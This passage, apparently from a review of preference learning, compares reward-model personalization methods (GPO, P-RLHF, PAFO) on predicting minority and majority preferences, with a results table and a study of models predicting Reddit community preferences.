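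Group-specific models should in principle do better for minorities, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately reward models predict the choices of people with common and uncommon preferences. GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods for personalizing a reward model. The figures are percentages on two benchmarks.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
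|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The ordinary model's accuracy of 31.5 percent is worse than a coin toss, which means it usually predicted the opposite of what the minority wanted. Although GPO is meant to adapt to different people, it did little better on one benchmark and much worse on the other. Zhao and colleagues explain that common preferences still dominate the training data.

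PAFO got the best result by first training a specialized model for each group and then training a single model to imitate all of them. The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. Minorities gained a great deal and the majority lost almost nothing, but a gap of 16 points remained on Personal-LLM and 4 on DSP.

Small groups remain hard to serve because they supply little data. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a description of a Reddit community and asked which of several replies (four on average) its members would prefer. The best model was right 40 percent of the time, and accuracy was lower for small communities than for popular ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a small community risks being outvoted in a larger pool, and if it gets its own context, the system has only that community's few examples to learn from.
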